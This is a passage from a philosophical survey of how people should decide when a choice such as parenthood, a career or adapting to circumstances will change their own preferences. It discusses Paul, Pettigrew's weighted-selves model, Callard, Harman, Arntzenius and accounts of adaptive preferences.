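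To test this, they repeated the survey with 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40 and found the same order of considerations. Then they asked the participants to imagine a machine that could let them experience being a parent in a possible future for 24 hours and bring them back with vivid memories. Seventy-six per cent said they would go, and 91 per cent of those would pay. The median amount was $150, but a few people named enormous sums, which raised the mean to $137,450. Interest was highest, at 96 per cent, among people who wanted children but weren't certain about it. Among those who were very certain they did not want any, 47 per cent would go.

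So people want to know what parenthood would be like, especially if they are undecided. Curiosity about time travel alone wouldn't explain why the undecided want to know more. But people can want information without giving it half the weight in a decision, and $150 is not much to pay for information that someone thinks the choice to have a child depends on. The participants were also spending imaginary money, and a day as a parent would teach them about their future finances and relationship as well. Chituc and colleagues claim only that the bias "may be in effect". If it is, the 65 per cent figure means little, because some choices would count as settled only under weights that people would reject once they knew what parenthood was like.

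### Whether these experiences are harder to predict

If Paul is right, people should be worse at predicting how they will feel after a transformative experience than after an ordinary one. Mathony and Messerli tested this by combining earlier studies of how well people forecast their own happiness. In a typical study, one group predicts how happy it will be after some event, and another group reports how happy it is afterwards. Some of the events, such as a diagnosis of HIV, were arguably transformative, while others, such as a football match, were not. People's predictions were inaccurate for both kinds of event, usually because they expected the event to affect them more than it did. Their predictions were no less accurate for the transformative events than for the others.

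Paul can say that she does not equate the value of an experience with happiness, though she often treats the two as going together. She could also point out that these studies measure groups. If half of all parents end up happier than they expected and half less happy, the average prediction may be nearly right even though every individual prediction is wrong, and each couple wants to know about their own case. The comparison also assumes that transformative and ordinary events are otherwise alike, but a diagnosis and a football match differ in many other ways.

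The result still challenges Paul's distinction between transformative and ordinary experiences. People also forecast ordinary events poorly, partly because of projection bias, but she doesn't conclude that nobody can rationally decide to go to a football match. If forecasts about parenthood are no worse, she needs another reason for treating them as worthless. This argument holds whether the forecasters imagined the event or relied on what others had told them. If they relied on others' accounts, the result supports Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa.

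### Combining the replies

Some of these replies work better for some choices than for others. In *Breaking Up Rationally*, Villiger and de Vries (2025) therefore arrange several of them as steps for deciding whether to leave a partner, with each step used only if the previous one has not settled the matter. Someone who has been in a relationship for four months, has ended several like it and was recently single can predict well enough what leaving would be like. After ten years, with a shared home and perhaps children, leaving may be transformative.

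They begin with moral reasons, such as harm to the children, which might decide the question whatever leaving would feel like. They agree with Paul, against Reuter and Messerli, that the unknown experience might outweigh money and other non-moral considerations. Next, the person tries to imagine leaving as well as she can, using memories of earlier break-ups, living alone or losing someone she loved. If that isn't enough, she turns to the testimony of people who resemble her, or to studies if their results are fairly clear. She then looks for a way to divide the decision into smaller ones. For example, a couple could separate for a few months before deciding whether to make it permanent.

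A trial separation gives her some of the experience while she can still go back, so it avoids Paul's problem better than any amount of testimony. It works less well the more it changes her, because she will then judge it by preferences she acquired during the trial. A couple considering a first child can't try parenthood for three months and then return to their old life. When none of these steps settles the matter, Villiger and de Vries fall back on Paul's own proposal, in which the person asks herself whether she wants to find out what life without her partner is like.

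## Whether to decide by present, past or future preferences

Anne and her partner John used to dream of starting a family. She now prefers travelling the world with him, but she expects that if she had a child she would prefer settling down. Suppose that, unlike the parents in Paul's argument, she can foresee this change well enough to put numbers on it:

| | Settling down with a child | Travelling |
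|---|---|---|
| Past Anne | 2 | 1 |
| Present Anne | 1 | 2 |
| Later Anne, as a mother | 2 | 1 |

She now prefers to travel, but she used to prefer having the child, and she would also prefer it as a mother. What she should do therefore depends on which of these preferences count.

### Present preferences only

Yoaav Isaacs defends the present-preference rule and thinks the case is easy, and that Anne should keep travelling. Under this rule, what she would want as a mother matters only if she cares about it now. Isaacs accepts that if Anne's later self will want the opposite of what she wants now, she should stop that self from getting it.

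This follows if rational choice is about finding means to one's ends. It would be odd for Anne to work towards an end she has given up or has not yet adopted. But some people find the opposite view just as obvious. The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) considers someone who values time with friends above time with a child and knows that parenthood would reverse this. The writer thinks it would seem irrational to decide by current utilities alone.

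A defender of the present-preference rule can soften it by pointing out that people usually care about their later selves. When Luke realises that at seventy he will want to retire and go fishing, he may start wanting to save for it. His present preferences then include a concern for his later ones, so counting the later ones separately would count them twice.

But Luke might instead despise the idle man he will become, and save less so that man can't afford a boat. By the present-preference rule he has made no mistake, though saving less will leave him poor at seventy. A defender of the rule can consistently say that Luke is imprudent but not irrational. That still leaves open how a prudent person would choose, which is a large part of what Anne wants to know.

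In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) answers the double-counting point by distinguishing what a person values at a given time, such as Anne's present love of travel, from the values she should use to make a decision. How far Anne should defer to a later self who doesn't love travel is a question about which values to use, and she can't settle it by pointing to her present love of travel.

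### Preferences about preferences

Anne could instead ask which preferences she would like to have. In the standard example, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1971, a drug addict prefers taking the drug to abstaining but would prefer not to have that preference. His higher-order preference supports accepting a treatment that removes the craving.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit applied the idea to what she called big decisions, which change the core of a person, can't be undone, and leave the person thinking about the option she turned down. In a 2006 paper she described a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends had after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. She thought second-order preferences were crucial to making sense of such choices. Before he had a child, the man preferred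 not to have the preferences he later had as a father.

If Anne would rather be a woman who wants to settle down, this approach favours having the child. But her higher-order preference may change too. Once she is a mother, she might wish she still longed to travel. She would then need a third-order preference to choose between her two second-order ones, and that could change as well. Pettigrew thinks few people have considered preferences much above this level. He gives the example of someone who likes *The X Factor*, wishes he preferred Handel, and has a third-order preference to be at peace with his low tastes.

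Pettigrew also asks why the higher-order preference should win when the levels conflict. Someone who believes the temperature is below 15°C but denies it is below 30°C can restore consistency by giving up either opinion. Similarly, the man who is ashamed of watching *The X Factor* could learn to love Handel or stop looking down on the show. Higher-order preferences often come from reflection, which can improve a person's preferences by exposing a cycle among them. If the preferences were already consistent, though, it is unclear whether to judge the change by the old ones or the new ones.

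One could reply that people live better when they satisfy preferences they endorse. This is plausible for the addict, but less so for Anne. On average, parents' satisfaction with life falls after a birth and stays below its earlier level for several years, so a woman who has a child because she wishes she wanted one may well end up less satisfied.

The addict is also a special case if before the treatment he wishes he were free of the craving, and afterwards he is glad that he is. His earlier and later selves then share a higher-order preference, as Anne's may not, so it is hard to tell whether that preference should decide the matter because it is higher-order or because both selves share it.

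### Equal concern for every time of life

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that a reason doesn't depend on when a person has the corresponding desire. If a man will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks, he has a reason to learn it now, even if he doesn't currently want to learn it or help his later self. Philosophers call this equal treatment of different times temporal neutrality.

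Nagel saw that changing values make prudence harder to apply. He imagined a man who values risk and strong emotion but expects to value security and wealth in twenty years. If the man thinks those later values are worthless, he may disregard them. But if he regards both sets as mere preferences about how to live, prudence requires him to take account of both, for instance by not closing off the life he will later want. Anne seems to be in the second position, since she doesn't think that mothers who prefer staying at home are mistaken, but she can't keep both options open forever.

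Full neutrality would also cover past preferences. Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) describes a most prudent life as one in which a person always acted so as to best coordinate and satisfy his past, present and future desires. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a well-known case against counting past desires. Suppose that for many years of his youth a man wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would go on wanting it. Now he has no desire to write poems. If his past desire was strong and lasting enough, a fully neutral view gives him a strong reason to write them anyway. Hardly anyone accepts that, but those who reject it have to explain why future preferences should count if past ones don't.

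A natural explanation is that the young man is no longer there to enjoy the poems, whereas a later self will have to live with what the present one decides. This suggests rating each moment of a life by the preferences the person has at that moment. Pettigrew's counterexample is Chinara, who is deciding whether to write a novel. While writing it, she will want very much to have finished a book but won't value the writing itself. Once it is finished, she will no longer care about having written one. She would never have what she wants at the time she wants it, yet it hardly seems irrational for her to write the novel. So something other than satisfaction at the time must count, and some of the poet's past desires might count in the same way.

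Pettigrew thinks we may, and perhaps sometimes must, give weight to the preferences of past selves whose sacrifices have benefited us. If Anne can afford a child only because she spent her twenties working and saving for a family, she may owe something to her younger self. A man who lives on money he once saved so that he could write poetry has more reason to write some than a man who only dreamed of it. On this account, a past self's claim comes from what that self gave up, so most abandoned ambitions would carry little or no weight.

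A further practical difficulty is that Anne may not remember how much she used to want a family. Averaging over several possible past selves, as one does with possible later selves, would not solve this, because she owes something only to the past self who actually saved.

### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew's own proposal is a compromise between all these selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he explains that after years of wondering whether to adopt a child, he came to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. To make a choice, he takes a weighted average of the selves' utilities, with weights that add up to 1.

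Suppose that Anne gives her past self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.6 and her later self 0.3. Then:

- Settling down: (0.1 × 2) + (0.6 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) = 1.4
- Travelling: (0.1 × 1) + (0.6 × 2) + (0.3 × 1) = 1.6

So she should travel. With these utilities, that holds whenever her present self has more than half the weight. The present-preference rule is the special case in which her present self has all the weight.

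Now suppose that motherhood might affect her in either of two ways. One possible later self values settling down at 2, as before, and the other at 5, while both value travelling at 1. If each is equally likely, they split the later self's weight and get 0.15 each. Together they add (0.15 × 2) + (0.15 × 5) = 1.05 to the score for settling down, where the single later self added 0.6. They still add 0.3 to the score for travelling. The totals are:

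- Settling down: 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.05 = 1.85
- Travelling: 0.1 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.6

She should now have the child, although she still prefers travelling and gives her present self most of the weight. The present-preference rule could never give this result, because it ignores how strongly a later self would want something.

Pettigrew averages only utilities, and thinks Anne should use her current beliefs. When someone chooses for a group, the other members can't complain if she relies on her own best estimate of the facts, because they all want that estimate to be accurate. They could complain if she relied only on her own wants. One objection is that the members of a group exist at the same time, whereas Anne's later selves don't exist yet and most of the possible ones never will. Isaacs can therefore say that nobody is outvoted when Anne decides alone. But whatever Anne chooses, some later Anne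 will exist and have to live with the choice.

The last two calculations include Anne the mother's rating of a life of travel, which is questionable because no such mother will exist if Anne travels. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, illustrates the problem with someone considering marriage. She knows that if she marries she will prefer being single, and that if she stays single she will prefer being married, so she can't simply choose the life that she will prefer. Bykvist concludes that how a person would have felt about a life, had she never led it, is irrelevant to what she prudentially ought to do.

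Pettigrew's exact formula satisfies this, since it scores a life using only the ratings of selves who belong to that life. To apply it to Anne, we need to know how she would rate travelling after years of doing it. If she would still give it 2, travelling scores (0.1 × 1) + (0.6 × 2) + (0.3 × 2) = 1.9, slightly more than the 1.85 for settling down. The answer has changed again, this time without any change in the weights or in the mother's feelings about her child.

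### How much each self should count

Pettigrew sees few strict requirements on the weights a person gives her past, present and future selves, but he thinks some weights are more reasonable than others. He follows Parfit's idea that what matters between two selves is how closely they are connected. They may be connected because one benefits from a past self's sacrifice, or because they share memories and beliefs. Since shared memories and beliefs usually fade with time, a person may give less weight to selves in the distant future. He also thinks a self deserves more weight the closer its values are to her present ones, at least where those values bear on the decision. If Anne and her later self disagree about whether to have children, for example, their agreement about who should be prime minister adds little to the weight that self deserves in that decision.

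He illustrates the effect of similar values with the example of Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give 10 per cent of his payments to effective charities after he retires. Fernando wants to sign up, and the decision is binding, but he knows that at retirement he will want his children to have the money. Suppose he now values donating at 6 and keeping the money at 4, while his later self will value them at 3 and 8. If his present self has a weight of 0.7 and his later self 0.3, keeping the money scores 5.2 and donating scores 5.1. If his later self valued keeping the money at 20, keeping it would score 8.8, and donating would still score 5.1.

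Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for Fernando to give in just because his later self is more extreme. He answers that a more extreme later self is also further from Fernando's present values and so gets less weight. Whether this is enough depends on how fast the weight falls. If it fell from 0.3 to 0.1, donating would win by 5.7 to 5.6. If it fell only to 0.2, keeping the money would still win by 7.2 to 5.4. Pettigrew says the two effects balance out, but the general idea that closer selves count for more doesn't guarantee this.

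Because people can choose the weights, it is also unclear how much guidance the theory gives. Anne's first calculation favoured travelling because her present self had 0.6 of the weight. At 0.4 it would have favoured the child. If the reasons for choosing one figure over the other are partly moral, as a debt to a past self seems to be, she has to settle some moral questions before she can work out what is rational. People may actually make such decisions this way, but it requires more of them than standard decision theory does.

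### Comparing one self's utilities with another's

All these sums assume that a utility of 2 means the same for each of Anne's selves. Pettigrew treats utility as the strength of a desire, measured by the risks a person would take. Suppose a woman's worst outcome has a utility of 0 and her best a utility of 1. If she would be as happy with a guaranteed year of travel as with a gamble that has a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the year of travel has a utility of 0.7.

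This gives each self a scale but doesn't connect the scales. Since utility scales are arbitrary, the mother's 2 and 1 could just as well be 4 and 2. In Anne's first calculation, doubling them would raise settling down from 1.4 to 2.0 and travelling only from 1.6 to 1.9, so she should have the child. She needs a reason for choosing one scale over the other before she can use the theory.

The economist John Harsanyi suggested that people compare utilities by empathy. Anne would ask whether she would rather be her present self, losing a job, or her later self, watching her child lose one. But a big change of values makes the later self hard to imagine, and that is when Anne most needs the comparison. Another proposal, the zero-one rule, sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and everyone's best at 1. Pettigrew objects with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining worse and worse tortures. Each new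 torture becomes his 0, which raises the utility of the outcomes above it. The rule therefore implies that Michael would get more utility from a lemon ice cream just because he had imagined a worse torture.

A third method, which Jacob Ross proposed for comparing moral theories, matches the earlier and later scales by using two things whose value has stayed the same. Becoming a mother might not affect how much Anne likes chocolate ice cream or lemon sorbet. If she rated them 2 and 1 before and 4 and 2 afterwards, halving the later numbers puts both selves on one scale. This seems more promising within one life than between two people, because a later self remembers something of what the earlier one felt. Pettigrew thinks that none of the standard methods quite works for changing selves but that something closely related does. With any such method, it is hard to know what has stayed the same.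 A new mother may say that nothing else matters to her as much as it used to. If ice cream really matters less to her, using it to match the scales would make her love for her child look greater than it is.

### Becoming easy to please

A more worrying consequence of counting later satisfaction is that it can favour a choice because that choice would change the person's values. People's values often adapt to their circumstances, and studies of police recruits suggest that training makes them value conformity more. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has to choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She values conservation work at 5 and would still do so if she chose it. She values police work at 3 now but would value it at 10 once it had changed her. If she gives no weight to her past self, the weighted average of her present and later values is higher for police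 work when her later self has more than 2/7 of the weight.

That may be acceptable for a career. But suppose that a woman lives under an oppressive regime and can either work to reduce the oppression or learn to approve of it. Her past and present selves value the society as it is at 2. All her selves would value the less oppressive society at 4. If she learnt to approve of the regime, her later self would value the unchanged society at 9. With equal weights, the result is:

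- Working for change: (4 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 4
- Learning to approve: (2 + 2 + 9) / 3 ≈ 4.3

So she should learn to approve of the oppression, even though she could have reduced it. Pettigrew finds this conclusion intolerable and calls the argument the Stoic objection, after the philosophers who advised people to fit their desires to the world.

One of his answers is to give no weight to a self whose values are morally impermissible. This handles the oppressive regime but not milder cases, such as someone who drops every ambition that proves difficult and comes to love whatever is left. For those, he gives less weight to selves whose values are further from the person's present ones, so a self who has come to love what she now rejects should get little weight. If the woman's later self had a weight of 0.2, learning to approve would score only (0.8 × 2) + (0.2 × 9) = 3.4. He also notes that we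 accuse people of selling out when they swap their values for ones that are easier to satisfy, and that we disapprove more the further their values have moved.

This reply can lead a person to reverse her earlier decisions, because weights that depend on how close each self is to the present one shift as she changes. Giving every self the same fixed weight would prevent that, but equal weights led to the Stoic objection. Pettigrew accepts the reversals because he doesn't think being exploitable by a trader makes a person irrational.

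Bykvist's principle doesn't remove the problem. It excludes what the woman would have thought of a society she never lived in, but not her later contentment, which is part of a life she would lead. He could answer that his subject is prudence, which concerns what is good for the person herself, and that becoming content with oppression might be prudent but still wrong because of what it does to others. That answer is persuasive where other people suffer, but less so for the man who abandons his ambitions, since he seems to have let down only himself.

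Some economists have studied the same trade-off without asking how people ought to resolve it. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), Douglas Bernheim and three co-authors model people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A trait they call mindset flexibility determines how much weight a person puts on the worldview she expects to have, compared with the one she has now. Someone with no flexibility judges every future by her present worldview, as Isaacs recommends. Someone with complete flexibility judges it by the worldview she will have then, so she has every reason to adopt one that makes her circumstances look good. If Anne were sure to become the mother who values settling down at 5, and ignored her past self, she would have the child whenever her flexibility was above 1/4. At exactly 1/4, she would value settling down at (0.75 × 1) + (0.25 × 5) = 2,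 the same as travelling. The model can therefore explain why two people with the same tastes and prospects choose differently.

Pettigrew's appeal to closeness protects bad values as well as good ones. Suppose a man already approves of the oppression around him and could come to hate it by making friends with its victims. His reformed self would be just as far from his present values as the woman's corrupted self was from hers, so closeness alone would give both the same low weight. Pettigrew doesn't want people to be trapped in this way, and he warns against the "parochialism or conservatism" of never leaving one's present values. He could give the man's present self no weight because its values are impermissible, but then he would be deciding the case by a moral judgement about the two sets of values rather than by the distance between them.

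## When coming to want something new is reasonable

Someone who comes to hate oppression seems to have changed for the better, and someone who comes to approve of it seems to have changed for the worse, even if their values changed by the same amount. To explain why, we have to judge the change itself, not just how to choose when we expect to change. Philosophers have considered the person's reasons for changing, whether she is glad afterwards, how the change came about, and whether the new preference would survive if she knew all the facts.

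These tests can disagree about the same case. Clara and Ines both wanted to be airline pilots from childhood. At twenty-two both failed the eyesight test, which closed the career to them for good, and they became mathematics teachers. At thirty neither wants to fly for a living, and neither would retrain if the airlines dropped the rule. Clara had decided that her longing was making her miserable, and she threw herself into teaching in the hope of coming to love it. Ines made no such decision, but within weeks of failing the test she found flying dull and was telling friends that a pilot's job was no better than a bus driver's.

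### Reasons a person knows to be incomplete

Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who, like Clara, work at caring about something new. Her main example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music more than she does. In Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), Callard asks why the student should bother. The natural answer is that classical music is great, but the student doesn't see it that way yet, and if she did, she wouldn't need the class.

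The student may have other good reasons to attend, such as wanting a good grade or wanting to impress someone. But if these were her only reasons, she would lose nothing if she got the grade and still found music boring. And if she came to like music only as a means to the grade, her new preference would derive from something she already wanted. Callard wants to explain how a person can rationally come to value music for its own sake.

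Callard's answer is what she calls a proleptic reason, which anticipates a value the person can't yet fully see. The student has a poor idea of what is good about music, knows that it is poor, and expects to improve it by listening. As Thomason explains in a review of *Aspiration*, Callard thinks people can act rationally for the sake of a good even though they know their idea of it is slightly wrong. Until the music itself can hold her attention, the student relies on substitute motives. She might promise herself chocolate if she stays awake through a symphony, or compete with a classmate at telling composers apart. Unlike the student who only wants the grade, she would feel cheated if these were all she got out of the class.

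This account suggests a different approach to Paul's puzzle about transformative experiences. Paul's couple had to judge parenthood in a single decision, without having experienced it. According to Thomason, Callard treats such changes as gradual and uneven, and moments of decision as parts of a longer process. The music student never has to judge the end result in advance, because she learns a little more from each concert about what she is working towards, and she can stop. This approach helps less with parenthood, because nobody can have a child gradually.

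Bernard Williams's account of reasons seems to leave little room for reasonably coming to want something new. In a 1979 paper he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motives she already has. In one of his examples, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He has no reason to drink it, because he would lose the motive if he corrected his mistake. In another, the family of Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors did, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thought the family is wrong if no amount of clear thinking would lead Owen from his own motives to joining.

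In *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, Heathwood describes the wider dispute about where reasons to act come from. A desire-based view holds that they come only from a person's desires, a value-based view that they come only from facts about what is good, and a hybrid view that they come from both. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that the familiar kinds of reason can't justify the student's efforts, and considers what this means for views like Williams's.

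But Williams counted loyalties, emotional reactions and dispositions to find things valuable as motives, and he thought imagination could create new desires during deliberation. A student who suspects that she is missing something already has a motive of this kind, and could reason from it to taking the music class. Callard can answer that a vague suspicion is too weak to justify hundreds of hours of listening, whereas the value of music easily justifies them. But the student can't confirm that value beforehand, and a recruit to a cult may also suspect that its teachings will make sense once she has devoted herself to them. If the music student has a good reason and the recruit doesn't, the difference must be that music is worth loving and the cult isn't. So Callard's account, unlike Williams's, depends on a separate judgement about what is valuable.

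Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard's aspirants are strangely joyless, respecting their pursuits intellectually but having no desire to engage in them. Most people who sign up for a music class already enjoy some pieces and are curious about others, and Williams's account is enough for them. Callard's is needed mainly for the student who has to bribe herself with chocolate, and it is fair to ask how often such a student comes to love music.

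Clara has a proleptic reason if she had some inkling of what is good about teaching, perhaps from the time her brother finally understood fractions because of her. She also has a reason that Williams would recognise, since she wanted to stop being miserable. But that wish doesn't show that teaching is worth wanting, since a pill that killed her interest in flying would have satisfied it just as well. Ines had no reasons for changing, because she didn't set out to change, but that doesn't make her change unreasonable. People who grow fond of a melody through repeated hearing don't do so for a reason either, and nobody thinks they have done anything wrong.

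### Whether it counts that one will be glad

Both women are glad to be teachers. If someone had told them at twenty-two that they would be, they might have taken it as a reason to start looking forward to the job. Philosophers disagree about whether it would have been a reason. Shemmer writes in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that Parfit thought desire-based views had a serious weakness because they can't explain why future reasons have authority now. Shemmer also reports that defenders of these views have split over whether only current desires are a basic source of reasons.

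In a test case from Nagel, a person wants to eat a persimmon tomorrow, but the desire will be short-lived. Nagel thought acting on such a desire was plainly irrational. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) replies that a view on which only current desires count can make sense of both such conduct and ordinary prudence. If Nagel is right, a desire about the future needs some support from what the person will want then. A harder question is whether later approval is enough without a present desire.

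People often treat the preferences they expect to have later as a guide to what they should do now. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing between working on her paper and going to a film. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day that she had. This reasoning seems good, but the same reasoning is clearly bad in some other cases. A drug might lead someone to make terrible choices and be delighted with them all, and an explorer might foresee that misleading evidence will convince her that her expedition was worthwhile. So Harman sets aside cases in which the later gladness would be unreasonable or due to misleading evidence, and asks whether the reasoning works in the rest.

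Elizabeth Harman argues that expecting to be glad you made a choice often gives you no reason to make it. A fourteen-year-old, for example, may be thinking of having a baby now. If she waits until she is older, she will get a better education and be a better mother. If she has the baby now, she will love him and will not wish she had waited, because then she would never have had him. She can predict this later preference, and it will be reasonable, but it gives her no reason to have a baby at fourteen.

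Harman thinks the bad argument relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It says that if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and expects to be in no worse a position to judge then, she should have that preference now. Some philosophers accept the same principle for beliefs. Beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change, so a person can treat her well-placed later self as an expert. Preferences have no such fixed target. A person can reasonably prefer the world in which someone she loves exists, or has become who they are, even if another world would have been better. The mother knows nothing relevant at twenty that she didn't know at fourteen, but she now has a child she loves.

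A simpler diagnosis is that the girl could use the same reasoning to show that she should wait, since she would then have a different child and be glad of that too. Harman thinks this is true but doesn't fully explain what is wrong with the argument. When people expect to be glad whatever they do, they usually conclude that either choice is reasonable, but having a baby at fourteen is not. Choosing whichever option would bring more gladness doesn't work either. In another of Harman's examples, Mary has four children and barely makes ends meet. A fifth would leave them all considerably worse off, but Mary would be far more glad of a fifth child than of having prudently stopped at four.

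Harman's most disputed example concerns parents who can give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they don't, they will later love the adult that deafness helped shape, and it will be reasonable for them not to wish he were someone else. Many deaf adults are likewise glad that nobody cured them. Harman thinks these preferences are reasonable but don't show that parents should refuse the implant. She assumes that deafness limits a person's life in ways that deaf culture doesn't make up for, which she admits is controversial. The example of the fourteen-year-old supports the main point without that assumption.

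Harman argues that later gladness can be evidence that a choice is right, but never makes it right. For example, if someone works on her paper, things will go better, which is both why she will be glad she did it and why she should do it. Later gladness is not evidence when it would come from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

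Harman applies this to someone who doesn't mind being lazy and likes challenging authority, but who knows that the army would make him tough, respectful and pleased with the change. She thinks his expected pleasure is no reason to enlist, though she accepts that this is less obvious. The music student will also be glad because of how the class has changed her, and it would be strange if her later love of music were no evidence of whether the class was worthwhile. The cases may differ in what the changed person has learnt. The student can now hear things in a symphony that she used to miss, while the young mother has not discovered that fourteen is a good age to have a child. The soldier could be like either, depending on whether he has learnt what discipline is good for or has merely got used to it.

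Decision theorists have a mathematical version of the principle. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, starts from the maxim that rational people shouldn't be able to foresee regretting their decisions, and names it after Edith Piaf. His principle of Desire Reflection says that, for any proposition X:

present desirability of X = expected value of the later desirability of X

The principle allows tastes to change. As a note to *No Regrets* explains, someone may like bananas better today and know that she will like oranges better tomorrow. But she must not want a banana for tomorrow's lunch if she knows that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that lunch. Similarly, if the musician foresees that a year at the bank will change her, she would already have to want a banker's life for the years that follow.

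Arntzenius supports this with a money pump like the one that cost the musician two fees. Someone pays 10 cents to change an order from orange juice to coffee, and 10 cents the next day to change it back. He concedes that she could foresee this and refuse to pay the first time, but he still finds the switch worrying. The case of Harman's girl is a more serious problem for the principle. Once she has decided to conceive, she can foresee her later preference, and the principle requires her to adopt it at once.

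However, Arntzenius relies only on a weaker principle, which forbids a foreseeable difference between present and later desires if it would come merely from new evidence. A better-informed later self is like a friend who has the same values and started with the same beliefs, but has since learned something he isn't allowed to pass on. One should follow such a friend's advice. If Clara, before her first week in a school, thinks she is equally likely to end the week rating the job at 8 or at 2, purely because of what she finds out, she should now rate it at (0.5 × 8) + (0.5 × 2) = 5. If she rates it at 3, she is ignoring something she already knows about her own evidence. The blog post *Desire Reflection* sketches a proof that the principle for desires follows from the one for beliefs, provided that nothing like a knock on the head intervenes.

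The weaker principle is much easier to accept, but it does not cover cases where experience changes what a person wants without informing her. By thirty, Clara and Ines have learnt some things that count in favour of their new preference, such as how much they enjoy explaining a proof. They have also grown attached to their pupils and to the people they have become, and that part of their gladness would have been just as strong in some other job. If their eyesight had been better, they might now be equally glad to be pilots.

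### The fox and the grapes

None of this distinguishes the two women, who are glad for much the same reasons, but the way their preferences changed does. Ines resembles the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In the title chapter of *Sour grapes* (1983), Elster calls a preference adaptive if a person has adjusted it in this way to what is possible. He was concerned with utilitarians, who judge a society by how far it satisfies people's wants. By their standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

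In the usual telling, the fox wrongly decides that the grapes are sour. If he had instead lost his taste for sweet things, he would have made no mistake. Ines may have done some of each. The remark about bus drivers is partly a claim about what pilots do all day, which she could check, but her boredom with flying isn't a claim that could be true or false.

Elster contrasted adaptive preferences with what he called character planning, in which a person knows that some options are closed and deliberately shapes her wants to fit the others. Clara did this. Since both women adjusted to the same closed door, it is hard to say why only one process should be suspect. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds several answers in Elster and rejects each as it stands:

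- Sour grapes are a purely causal process, while the planner engineers the change. But deliberate changes have causes too.
- Sour grapes work unconsciously. But so does hunger, and nobody thinks that wanting lunch is a threat to autonomy.
- The planner follows her higher-order preferences. But a wife whose upbringing taught her to obey may wish that she didn't mind washing the dishes, and that wish may itself be a case of sour grapes.

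Colburn's own answer relies on autonomy, which he understands as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. Some influences, which he calls covert, prevent this because they have to stay hidden to work. If a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, the audience will want ice cream in the interval and suppose that they want it because it is nice. Once they learn about the frames, they will either find their own reasons for wanting it or treat the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames alone no longer explain a sincere preference. The influence on the fox is covert too, because he can't go on thinking the grapes sour while knowing that he thinks so only because they are out of reach. Clara, by contrast, knows exactly why she took up teaching and still prefers it.

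Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replied that this does not show anything wrong with covertly formed preferences. The cinema example may be persuasive largely because the managers tricked the audience for their own profit, which would be objectionable even if everyone enjoyed the ice cream. Nobody tricked Ines, whose own mind spared her some pain.

The philosopher John Christman proposed a more lenient historical condition in 1991. On his view, a person is autonomous in having a desire if she paid attention to how it developed and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. She must also be able to reflect on the process without self-deception or anything else that disables her judgement. If Ines had noticed at twenty-two that she was losing interest in flying, she might have been relieved. If so, she satisfies Christman's main condition, although she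 fails Colburn's standard. It is less clear that she could have reflected on the change without self-deception.

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, looks at the result instead, and argues that only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. As Colburn summarises it, the planner can adjust her reasons for her rankings, while the fox changes his ranking of one item and leaves his reasons alone. Ines still admires surgeons and ships' captains for their skill under pressure, and would be proud if her niece became a pilot, so by her own standards flying should still appeal to her. Clara now judges careers by what they do for other people, and ranks the surgeon above the pilot for that reason. An observer can check whether preferences are coherent without knowing what went on in either woman's mind. But if Ines's other preferences changed over the years to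 match her new view of flying, her ranking would become as coherent as Clara's, even though that view would have the same origin as before.

### Adapting to injustice

In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey separates Elster's complaint about autonomy from one made by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. They defend the capability approach, which judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. Sen argued that when people have got used to deprivation, their contentment is a poor guide to how well off they are. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, though there was no reason to think the widows were healthier. Nussbaum wrote about Jayamma, who did heavy work at an Indian brick kiln for less than the men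 earned, with no chance of promotion, and did not see this as something to protest about.

These cases go beyond sour grapes. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that Elster used the term only for an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one can't have. Someone who grew up expecting little may never have had the desire, and so has nothing to suppress. The philosopher David Enoch raises a similar worry about consent, because people usually form the preferences behind it, and give it, when their options are heavily restricted.

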